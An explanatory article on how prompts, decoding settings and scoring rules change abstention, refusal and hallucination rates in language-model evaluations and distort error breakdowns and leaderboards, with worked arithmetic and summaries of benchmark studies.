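# How prompts and decoding settings change non-answer rates in language-model evaluations, and what this does to error breakdowns

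## How a model's response becomes a right answer, a wrong answer or a non-answer

A language-model evaluation asks a model a fixed set of questions and counts the correct answers. For the rest, the model gave either a wrong answer or no gradable answer. The non-answer rate is the share of all questions with no gradable answer. It depends partly on the model's knowledge, but also on the wording of the prompt and on the decoding settings, which control how the model selects each word and how long its response can be.

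A prompt might ask how many hydrogen atoms are in one molecule of TNT and tell the model to finish with the word ANSWER, a colon and a number. The correct answer is 5, because toluene, the parent compound, has eight hydrogen atoms and three nitro groups replace three of them in TNT. If the model writes "ANSWER: 8", overlooking the replacement, the answer is wrong. If it writes that it does not know, the response is an abstention, which leaves the question open because of uncertainty or because the question cannot be answered. If it declines because the question concerns an explosive, the response is a refusal, a decision by the model or its provider on grounds of policy or scope. If it works out the number correctly but closes with "so the molecule has five hydrogen atoms", a program searching for the word ANSWER will not find it, and evaluators call this a format failure. If the response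 reaches the length limit before the model has finished the calculation, it is a truncation.

All five responses normally score zero, though only "ANSWER: 8" contains a chemistry mistake. The other four are non-answers. A harness error, such as a dropped connection or a bug in the scoring code, is also a non-answer. The harness is the software that sends the prompts, applies the limits, parses the outputs and computes the scores.

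### From the prompt to the last token

Inspect, the evaluation harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a convenient example because its rules are public. Each Inspect evaluation has a dataset of questions, a solver that answers them, and a scorer that grades the answers.

The solver starts with the prompt, which contains the question, the instructions, the required answer format and perhaps a few worked examples. Its wording affects most kinds of non-answer. An instruction may permit "I don't know", a strict format is easier to get wrong, and a word like "explosive" may trigger a safeguard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, mentions evaluators who rewrite prompts between runs to reduce refusals. It also warns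 about chat templates, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. A misconfigured template can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to spot in the overall score.

The model then writes its response one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The decoding software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution.

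Temperature reshapes the distribution before the software picks. At temperature $T$ the software in effect raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the response to the TNT question can start with only three tokens. "Toluene" has probability 0.6 and begins the working, "I" has 0.3 and begins "I'm not sure", and "Sorry" has 0.1 and begins a refusal. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens these probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which nearly doubles the chance of a refusal from the original 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Toluene" approaches 1. This limit is called greedy decoding, and in it the software always picks the most probable next token.

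Top-p sampling instead keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then samples from that set. With $p$ at 0.8, the response can never begin with "Sorry".

The numbers are invented, but they show why decoding settings can change a non-answer rate. A model picks the first token of an abstention or refusal the same way it picks any other token. With these probabilities, greedy decoding always produces an attempt. If "I" had been the most probable opening, greedy decoding would have led to "I'm not sure" every time. In practice, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that some variation remains even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

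Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The user may or may not see this trace. OpenAI describes its reasoning models as producing internal reasoning tokens before they respond. A setting usually called reasoning effort controls how much working the model does, and therefore how many tokens it produces before the answer.

A model can stop generating for several reasons, and the provider's interface usually reports which one applied. *Stop reasons and fallback*, Anthropic's documentation page for its Claude models, lists the natural end of a response, the token cap, a stop sequence, a refusal and a full context window, among others. The evaluator controls the token cap, which is the maximum number of tokens the model may generate for one response, and the stop sequences, which are strings that signal a halt. The context window is the most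 text, including the prompt, that the model can handle at once. The provider's safeguards may control refusals, which can arrive partway through a response. If the cap covers the reasoning trace as well as the visible answer, a long trace can use up all the tokens and leave the harness with an empty response.

### From the response to the score

Next the harness has to find the answer in the text. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes several methods. The simplest looks for the correct answer anywhere in the output, which is risky for the TNT question because the formula C7H5N3O6 contains a 5 whatever the model concludes. Another, `answer()`, suits prompts that ask for a closing ANSWER line. It extracts the text after ANSWER and compares it with the target. If the line is missing, the scorer marks the response incorrect with the reason code `invalid_response_format`.

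By those rules the five TNT responses come out as follows.

| What the model wrote | Why generation stopped | Reason code | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ANSWER: 8" | natural end | none | wrong answer |
| "I don't know." | natural end | `invalid_response_format` | abstention |
| "I can't help with questions about explosives." | natural end | `invalid_response_format` | refusal |
| "So the molecule has five hydrogen atoms." | natural end | `invalid_response_format` | format failure |
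| "Toluene has eight hydrogens, and each nitro group" | token cap | `invalid_response_format` | truncation |

Four different events share one code, but small changes in the responses would change how they are recorded. If the model had reached the cap during a hidden reasoning trace, the response would have been empty and the code would have been `no_response`. If the model had written "ANSWER: unknown", the scorer would have compared "unknown" with 5 and recorded an ordinary wrong answer. The stop reason identifies the truncation here, but an evaluator has to examine the text to distinguish the abstention from the refusal. Inspect has a standard code for refusals and lets scorers attach custom codes, so an evaluator can write a scorer that records these events separately.

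When no simple rule can check an answer, a second language model often grades it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks, uses such a grader. The reasoning trace is removed before the grader sees the response, and an empty visible output scores zero, even if the model reached the right answer in its trace. The grader can also fail, by returning a verdict that the harness cannot read. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts unreadable output from the model under test as incorrect, but if the grader's verdict is unreadable, it leaves the question unscored and excludes it from the average.

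That difference matters when the harness adds up the results. The policy gives the example of a run of four questions with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one crash during scoring and one unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because only the first two count in the denominator. (The example assumes the evaluator let the run continue after the crash; by default it would have aborted.) Non-answers from the model do count in the denominator. Under the conversion in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, a correct answer is worth 1, a partly correct one 0.5, and an incorrect or missing one 0. Inspect has a separate "no answer" label for empty responses and detected refusals, but when an evaluator runs each question several times, the default averaging turns the label into a zero before the metrics are calculated. The log keeps the original label for each run.

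Accuracy, coverage and attempted accuracy together give more information than accuracy alone. Suppose 100 questions yield 60 correct answers, 15 wrong ones and 25 non-answers. Accuracy, the correct answers divided by all questions, is 60%. Coverage, the share of questions with a gradable answer, is 75%. Attempted accuracy, the correct answers divided by the questions answered, is 80%. Accuracy equals coverage times attempted accuracy, so it can fall because of a drop in either one.

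### Abstention, refusal and responses that never finish

The literature does not use "abstention" and "refusal" consistently. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as any refusal to answer and traces it to three sources: the query may be unanswerable, the model may lack confidence in its response, or answering may conflict with human values. In the survey's formal model, each source gets a score between 0 and 1, and the system abstains completely if any score is zero. This makes sense for designing an assistant, but for someone reading evaluation results it merges two things that call for different responses, because an unanswerable query or a lack of confidence concerns knowledge, while a conflict with values concerns policy. Using "abstention" for the knowledge cases and "refusal" for the policy cases keeps them separate.

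Some responses fall between an answer and a non-answer. In the survey's example of partial abstention, a model says it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. If the parser can extract that guess, the response counts as an answer, however hedged.

Benchmarks can also use the word "refusal" for different behaviour. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science reserves "refusals" for cases due to safeguards. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents (models that use tools over many steps) on filling large tables from the web and found two patterns of refusal, neither of which seems to be due to safeguards. Some agents asked for clarification of a question they took to be ambiguous, which is closer to an abstention. Others said the requested table was too large for one output. Refusal rates from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

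Responses that reach a limit before giving an answer need a similar distinction, between loops and long reasoning. In a loop, the model repeats the same text or steps without making progress. Long reasoning can look identical, since it also uses up the token cap without giving an answer. But a model that is still eliminating possibilities may finish if it gets more tokens, while a looping model will probably keep repeating itself. Non-convergence is the neutral term for both, and means that the model gave no final answer within the allowed tokens, steps or time. Wong and colleagues have a category for agents that overflowed their context window, which includes both overly verbose intermediate steps and ineffective loops. A count of these overflows therefore doesn't show how many of the agents a larger window would have helped.

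### What error breakdowns are for

An error breakdown sorts a model's failures by type and gives each type's share of the total. These shares are called the error composition. The most obvious use of a breakdown is to diagnose why a model fails. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on 544 simple tasks, grouped in families of four closely related prompts, and had a language model assign causes to the wrong answers. It attributed about 73% of them to errors of visual perception, such as miscounting the objects in a picture. A second judge model chose the same cause in 84% of cases, which is somewhat reassuring, but human annotators only spot-checked the labels.

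Knowing what kind of error a model makes helps in choosing a fix. When the same researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on their strictest measure fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks. More reasoning is evidently not the main way to stop a model misreading images. Error breakdowns also help in comparing models. Claude Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer wrong answers than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but still scored lower, largely because of refusals, which the paper counts separately from wrong answers, truncations and harness errors.

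Wong and colleagues also sort failures with repairs in mind. They separate weaknesses in planning and in the use of evidence from what they call basic failures, such as malformed tool calls and broken tables. A clearer instruction might fix a broken table, but an agent that never tried to search for half the entries needs better planning.

All of this depends on the labels being right. Someone who sorted the TNT responses by reason code would see four format failures out of five and rewrite the format instructions, which would recover only one answer. The truncated response needs a higher length cap, the refusal needs different wording or a different safeguard setting, and the abstention may need no change if the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Correct labels can also mislead, because their shares may change with a setting even when the model's ability does not.

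Telling those two apart requires a definition of ability that does not change with the settings. A practical choice is forced-answer accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right when it must answer every one and the token cap is high enough that raising it further no longer changes the score. Under this measure, the model that wrote "I don't know" has to give its best guess at the number, and the model that ran out of tokens can finish the subtraction. A provider may still block a response when the model is told to answer, so the evaluator also has to record whether safeguards were on.

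This is a disputable definition of competence, because forcing a model to answer rewards lucky guesses and ignores its ability to recognise what it does not know. Wen and colleagues suggest that this ability may be a general capability in its own right. A single average also hides how dependable a model is. The top five models in Kelly and colleagues' study could solve every family of tasks at least once in 16 attempts, but their estimated rate of getting all 16 right ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

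## Why error shares change when competence does not

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 chemistry questions and makes it answer every one. The model gets 400 right and 600 wrong, so its forced-answer accuracy is 40%. Half of the wrong answers are conceptual errors, such as not knowing that the nitro groups in TNT replace hydrogen atoms. The other half are slips, such as knowing about the replacement but miscounting the remaining hydrogen atoms as 8 − 3 = 6.

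The evaluator then runs the same questions twice more, with prompts that allow the model to abstain. The prompt in setting A mentions this option briefly, while the prompt in setting B urges the model to abstain whenever it is unsure. The numbers are invented and assume that the model's answers to the questions it still attempts do not change.

| | Forced to answer | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
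| Right | 400 | 390 | 340 |
| Wrong: conceptual errors | 300 | 270 | 60 |
| Wrong: slips | 300 | 290 | 200 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 50 | 400 |

The model knows the same chemistry in all three columns, but someone who saw only the error breakdowns would probably conclude otherwise. Wrong answers make up 92% of the failures under A (560 of 610) and 39% under B (260 of 660). Conceptual errors make up 48% of the wrong answers under A and 23% under B, which could be misread as a sign that the model had learned most of the missing concepts and now needed only to check its arithmetic. Most of the fall in wrong answers comes from how failures are categorized. The fall in conceptual errors comes entirely from which questions the model skips.

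### The accounting identity

If $c$, $w$ and $n$ are the shares of all questions that end in a right answer, a wrong answer and a non-answer, then

$$c + w + n = 1$$

and a rise in one share has to come out of the others. Between A and B the non-answer share rises by 35 percentage points, from 5% to 40%. Accuracy falls by 5 points and the share of wrong answers by 30. The identity fixes the total of those two falls, but not how it divides between them.

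Random abstention shows the effect of the identity alone. If the model chose its 400 abstentions under B at random, it would skip 40% of the questions it would have got right and 40% of those it would have got wrong, leaving 240 right answers and 360 wrong ones. Wrong answers would then be 360 of 760 failures, or 47%, compared with 100% when the model had to answer. Most of the fall to B's 39% would therefore occur without the model exercising any judgement about which questions to skip. The wrong answers would stay evenly split, with 180 conceptual errors and 180 slips.

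Non-answers can lower the wrong-answer share of failures even when they replace only right answers. Suppose the model has to answer every question and would get 400 right and 600 wrong, but a token cap cuts off 100 of the responses that would have been right. That leaves 300 right answers, 600 wrong answers and 100 truncations. Wrong answers fall from 100% to 86% of failures, although their number is unchanged and accuracy is ten points lower. Readers need the counts to tell this case from one in which the model made fewer mistakes.

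### Which questions the model skips

A model that abstains when it is unsure does not skip questions at random. Under setting B it skips 15% of the questions it would have got right (60 of 400), 33% of those where it would have made a slip (100 of 300) and 80% of those where it would have made a conceptual error (240 of 300). The unequal rates change the mix of what remains. If $N_{con}$ and $N_{slip}$ are the numbers of conceptual errors and slips when the model must answer, and $s_{con}$ and $s_{slip}$ are the shares of each that it skips, then

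$$\frac{\text{remaining conceptual errors}}{\text{remaining slips}} = \frac{N_{con}}{N_{slip}} \times \frac{1 - s_{con}}{1 - s_{slip}}$$

For B the right-hand side is 1 × 0.20/0.67, or about 0.3, which matches the 60 conceptual errors and 200 slips in the table. For A the skip rates are only 10% and 3%, so the ratio stays close to one. If the two skip rates were equal, the mix of errors would stay the same however many questions the model skipped.

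A model may plausibly abstain more often when it lacks a concept than when it would make a slip. Without the concept, it may assign similar probabilities to several answers, which gives it a reason to abstain from the start, whereas a slip happens partway through working that seemed to be going well. But the direction could also be reversed. A model with a firm misconception will answer confidently and wrongly, and if it abstains mainly on long calculations, conceptual errors will make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

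Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, measured how well eleven models choose which questions to skip on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions built around common misconceptions. Each model listed the information it needed for a question and rated its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and it could answer only if the average rating reached a threshold. When the models had to reason step by step and answer every question, they got 13.1% wrong. With a threshold of 0.90, they answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell to 8.9% of all questions. Skipping the same share at random would have left about 11.5% wrong, so the models could partly identify the questions they were likely to get wrong.

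The models were not very good at choosing which answers to skip, though. Right answers fell from 86.9% of all questions to about 79%, a larger drop than the one in wrong answers. Şenol classes 31% of the abstentions as correct and the other 69% as lost value. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 reduced coverage by less than one point, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced it by another six. These figures are good evidence that models skip a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. They do not separate types of wrong answer, so the gap between conceptual errors and slips in the chemistry example remains an assumption.

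### How the usual measures score the two settings

Evaluators have several ways to turn the same counts into a headline number, and these disagree about whether B is an improvement.

| Measure | Calculation | Forced | A | B | B looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right / all | 40.0% | 39.0% | 34.0% | worse |
| Coverage | answered / all | 100% | 95.0% | 60.0% | worse |
| Attempted accuracy | right / answered | 40.0% | 41.1% | 56.7% | better |
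| Unconditional wrong-answer rate | wrong / all | 60.0% | 56.0% | 26.0% | better |
| Hallucination rate | wrong / (all − right) | 100% | 91.8% | 39.4% | better |
| Net score | 100 × (right − wrong) / all | −20 | −17 | 8 | better |

Under B, accuracy understates the model's forced-answer accuracy of 40% because it counts as failures 60 skipped questions that the model could have answered correctly, while attempted accuracy overstates it because the model skipped the questions it was worst at. If a model would do worse on the questions it skips than on the ones it answers, its forced-answer accuracy lies between these two measures. Under A the range is 39% to 41%, which is narrow enough for most purposes, but under B it is 34% to 57%. The error mix under B is even less certain, since conceptual errors could be anywhere from 9% to 70% of the total if nothing is known about the 400 skipped questions.

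Whether B is the better setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose each right answer scores one point, each abstention scores zero and each wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points. A then scores $390 - 560\lambda$ and B scores $340 - 260\lambda$, so they tie when $\lambda$ is one sixth. An evaluator should prefer B if they would set $\lambda$ higher than that, and A if they would set it lower. Neither choice requires believing that the model's competence in chemistry differs between the settings.

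### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built a test around this trade-off. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, without tools, on 6,000 short factual questions covering 42 topics. The prompt tells the model to give just the answer, but to say if it does not know or needs more context, because that is better than a wrong answer. The paper describes this as an instruction to answer only if confident. The prompt does not give the size of the penalty for a wrong answer.

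A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ now standing for the number of questions with each grade, in that order, the two main measures are

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

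Accuracy is $c$ divided by the same total that the index uses. The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator, so it is the same quantity as the wrong-answer share of failures, and every effect described above applies to it.

The "not attempted" grade covers more than abstentions. Under the grader's instructions, refusals and empty responses also get this grade, so a model that used up its token cap on hidden reasoning would be graded the same as one that admitted ignorance. The instructions also include an example of a response graded "not attempted" that disclaims any knowledge of who proposed a thought experiment, then names two candidates, one of them right.

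At launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero on the index. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the highest accuracy, 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. These rates imply that Grok 4 answered about 39% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%, which puts their index scores near 0 and −10. The whole gap comes from how often each model gave a wrong answer to the questions it could not get right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% but scored higher than GPT-5 because its hallucination rate was 26%.

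Jackson and colleagues point out that so few models scored above zero that one abstaining on every question would have ranked 4th of 36. No real model came close to abstaining that often; the two lowest attempt rates were 42% and 65%. They suggest halving the penalty for a wrong answer in a future version. In the chemistry example, this would raise setting A's score from −17 to 11, moving it above a model that never answers.

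Scores on the original questions later rose substantially. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the same leaderboard, at 1%. By the formula, about 99% of the questions it didn't answer correctly ended in partial answers or non-answers. The low rate is unlikely to reflect unusual knowledge in so small a model.

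In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced AA-Omniscience with version 1.1, dropping questions that had become too easy or that it had already published. It also renamed the index Net Score. The new version has 3,000 questions, and its results are not directly comparable with the old ones. By October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). On the leaderboard in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it has a Net Score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 is third at 46, although it has the highest accuracy of any model, 68%.

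The published figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, since 68 minus 22 is 46. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave partial answers or non-answers to more than a third. If the penalty for a wrong answer were half a point, the two would be almost level, at about 56 for Carbon and 57 for Fable 5.1. Their order on the leaderboard therefore depends on the size of the penalty as well as on their knowledge.

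Artificial Analysis combines the measures differently in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 points and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. Setting A would earn 4.3 of those 15 points and setting B would earn 6.4. A model that never answered would earn 5.0, more than setting A, because its hallucination rate would be zero.

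How evaluators treat refusals can change the counts behind a score. When safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how two testing companies handled this. Artificial Analysis found such fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index and included the older model's answers in the score. Vals AI published two sets of results, one with the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures measures what Fable 5 delivers by itself with its safeguards on, while the blended score is closer to what a customer with fallback enabled would get.

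### Three denominators for one rate

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, two of which had results that look much like settings A and B. It asked the models for short overviews of people, businesses, paintings and other subjects drawn at random from the database Wikidata. Each overview had to include three specified facts. Before the facts were checked, an automatic filter compared the response with a description of the subject and sorted it as aligned, hallucinated or abstained.

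Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave aligned responses to 38.80% of the questions. Llama abstained on 31.20% and hallucinated on 30.00%, while Gemma abstained on only 2.53% and hallucinated on 58.67%. An aligned response only has to resemble the description closely enough, so it may not be correct. When the researchers checked individual facts, about half were wrong or missing for both models.

The equal alignment rates do not quite establish that the two models have an equal breadth of knowledge, as Robertson and colleagues infer. Gemma attempted nearly every question, so even if it had recognised every subject it skipped, its rate would have risen only to about 41%. Llama skipped almost a third of the questions and would probably have recognised some of those subjects if it had tried. The comparison is between two models rather than two settings of one model, and their forced-answer results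 could well differ.

The size of the gap between them also depends on the denominator. The 30.00% and 58.67% figures are shares of all responses, but the same paper's main hallucination rate excludes abstentions and is 43.64% and 60.21%. Şenol calls wrong answers divided by all questions the "hallucination rate", while Jackson and colleagues divide by the questions the model did not get right. Applying all three calculations to both pairs gives the following rates.

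| Wrong or hallucinated responses as a share of | Setting A | Setting B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 56% | 26% | 59% | 30% |
| questions answered | 59% | 43% | 60% | 44% |
| questions not answered correctly (for the two models, not aligned) | 92% | 39% | 96% | 49% |

The model that abstains more does better in every row, but the gap between Gemma and Llama ranges from about 17 points to 47. Coverage links the top two rows, because the wrong share of all questions equals coverage multiplied by the wrong share of questions answered. For setting B that is 0.60 × 43.3%, or 26%. A reader can convert any of these rates into the others using coverage and accuracy, at least when there are no partial answers, but not using the label "hallucination rate" alone.

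KGHaluBench also gives credit for abstaining. Each response can earn up to three points for correct facts, and an abstention earns one. On the benchmark's weighted accuracy, which adjusts for question difficulty, Llama scores 28.89% and Gemma 19.54%. Credit for abstaining accounts for roughly 10 percentage points of Llama's score and 1 of Gemma's. Without that credit, the two would be nearly equal, at about 18% and 19%, so almost all of Llama's lead comes from abstaining more often.

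A weaker model can have a lower hallucination rate than a stronger one if it abstains more often, because the rate counts only answered questions. GPT-5-mini abstained on 49.67% of the questions and hallucinated on 7.69% of those it answered. GPT-5 abstained on 10.07% and hallucinated on 8.20% of those it answered. But GPT-5 gave an aligned response to about 83% of all questions, compared with about 46% for GPT-5-mini.

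## Instructions about when to say "I don't know"

In the chemistry example, settings A and B tied when each wrong answer was penalized one sixth of a point, because only one in seven of the extra answers under A was right. The same reasoning determines when a model should answer a single question.

Call the penalty $L$, and keep one point for a right answer and none for an abstention. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average. That is more than an abstention earns only when

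$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

For a penalty of one sixth, $t$ is one seventh. Larger penalties raise the threshold quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

An evaluator can also reward abstentions instead of penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores $t$, the model faces the same choice as before. When $t$ is 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

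Plain accuracy, the first row of the table, has no penalty for wrong answers, so a guess can never score lower than an abstention and may score higher. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 on average and an abstention scores zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, checked ten popular evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may score "I don't know" lower (3 or 4 out of 10) than a fair response with some hallucinations (5 or 6).

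Most prompts don't mention a penalty for wrong answers. The model still has to answer or abstain, so in effect it applies a confidence threshold set by its training and the prompt's wording. An evaluator can move that threshold by changing the wording, without changing what the model knows.

### Telling the model the score

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt and call this an open rubric. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, answered the questions first with no rubric and then with one that set the penalty to zero and told them never to abstain.

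| | Right | Wrong | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rubric | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rubric | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini without a rubric but less accurate with one. The rubric made almost no difference to o4-mini, which was already guessing on nearly every question, and its 0.4-point drop in accuracy is small enough to be chance. Without the rubric, GPT-5-mini left almost two thirds of the questions unanswered.

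The table also suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly been skipping questions it would have got wrong. Its non-answers fell by 61.7 percentage points, while right answers rose by 5.8 points and wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the newly given answers were right (5.8 out of 61.7). Of the answers it gave without a rubric, 43% were right. The 9% figure is a rough estimate because it assumes that the model's accuracy stayed about the same on questions it answered both times, which can't be checked from the totals. But the gap between 9% and 43% is large.

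By the threshold rule, the extra answers raise the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about a tenth of a point. Similarly, o4-mini's lead without a rubric disappears at a penalty of 0.08. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. But GPT-5-mini abstained on more than a quarter of the questions it could get right when it had to answer.

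The main experiment used four larger models. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 without a rubric to 0.46 when it was told to guess, while Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 changed by no more than 0.01. Non-answer rates can be worked out from the published scores. A model's accuracy minus its score at a penalty of 1 is its share of wrong answers, and the questions it got neither right nor wrong are non-answers. Without a rubric, Opus 4.5 left about 33% of the questions unanswered and the other three left between 1% and 7%, so they had little to gain from more guessing. If Opus 4.5 answered nearly every question when told to guess, about 27% of its new answers were right, three times GPT-5-mini's rate.

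The researchers then raised the stated threshold from 0 to 50%, 75% and 90%. With one exception, each increase led the models to abstain more. With a stated penalty of 1, all four also scored better than they did under the same penalty without being told about it. Grok 4, for example, went from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, so a model that abstained on every question would have beaten them. They moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. (The paper also tests a filter that abstains when two responses disagree, which belongs with the search and voting methods.)

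### When a stated penalty has little effect

Other experiments have found much weaker responses to the penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied it from 0.1 to 100 for ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The abstention rate barely changed, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions that the models usually got wrong.

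The prompt may be part of the reason. It gave the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but it also included the instruction "Provide your best answer in your own words" and a request for a confidence level. A model could reasonably interpret this as a request to answer. The model also had to work out the confidence threshold for answering, which the rubrics of Kalai and colleagues state. However, Wang and colleagues added an instruction to abstain when not confident enough, and this changed very little, so an unclear request cannot be the whole explanation.

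*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used the open rubric itself on smaller open-weight models. The main set was 12 checkpoints, saved at different stages of training, from four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 points on average, the opposite of what the rule requires. On as many as 40% of the questions, depending on the checkpoint, the model's choices across five thresholds were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its chance of being right. For example, it might abstain at a low threshold and answer at a higher one.

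A model might fail in this way because it cannot tell how likely its answer is to be right. To check, Moon showed the models their own earlier answers to 50 questions, told them the probability that each was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model following the rule should give an answer with an 80% chance of being right when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.04. Some of them partly relied on their own judgment of the answer instead of the probability they were given, which makes the result harder to interpret. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but a higher threshold still barely changed how often they abstained on real questions.

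Software can apply the threshold instead of the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and accepted the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. Coverage then fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini would also have lost far fewer points at high penalties if a program had acted on the model's reported confidence. The models evidently have some information about their own reliability that they don't use when the prompt only states a penalty. But converting that information into probabilities can be unreliable. When Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions (TriviaQA) and applied the result to another (PopQA), the method did worse at the 75% threshold than never answering.

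Whether models respond to a stated penalty therefore depends on the model and on the rest of the prompt. Four frontier models responded most clearly, and some of the weakest responses came from small models. But GPT-5-mini, which was unresponsive in one study, changed its behaviour completely in the other when it was told never to abstain, which is a simpler task than weighing a penalty.

### Permission, options, warnings and penalties

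Moon also compared different wordings on the same 500 questions. The table gives the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints. Prompts that stated a threshold set it at 75%.

| What the prompt said about abstaining | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| Threshold rule, plus a request to be brief | 9% |
| Threshold rule, paraphrase B | 10% |
| Threshold rule, original wording | 20% |
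| Threshold rule as point penalties | 24% |
| Threshold rule, paraphrase A | 35% |
| "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", no threshold | 54% |
| Permission to abstain, no threshold | 55% |
| The "I abstain" line and the threshold rule together | 91% |

Simple permission to abstain produced far more abstention than a rule with a numerical threshold. The line that offered "I abstain" as one of two allowed replies had about the same effect as permission when used alone, and raised the abstention rate above 90% when combined with the rule. Even with that line, the models didn't follow the rule, since raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The rate had little room to rise above 93%, but it was nearly as flat in several other models that started between 38% and 63%.

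An explicit instruction to say "I don't know" can have an equally strong effect. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one on PopQA, which asks many questions about obscure subjects. They told the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, then asked for a best guess after each abstention, which revealed the answer the model had withheld.

GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions without the "I don't know" instruction and 29% with it. Wrong answers fell from 53% to 22% of the answers it gave. The model withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but kept only 47% of those that would have been right. With the same instruction, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, withholding 47% of its wrong answers and keeping 84% of its right ones. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

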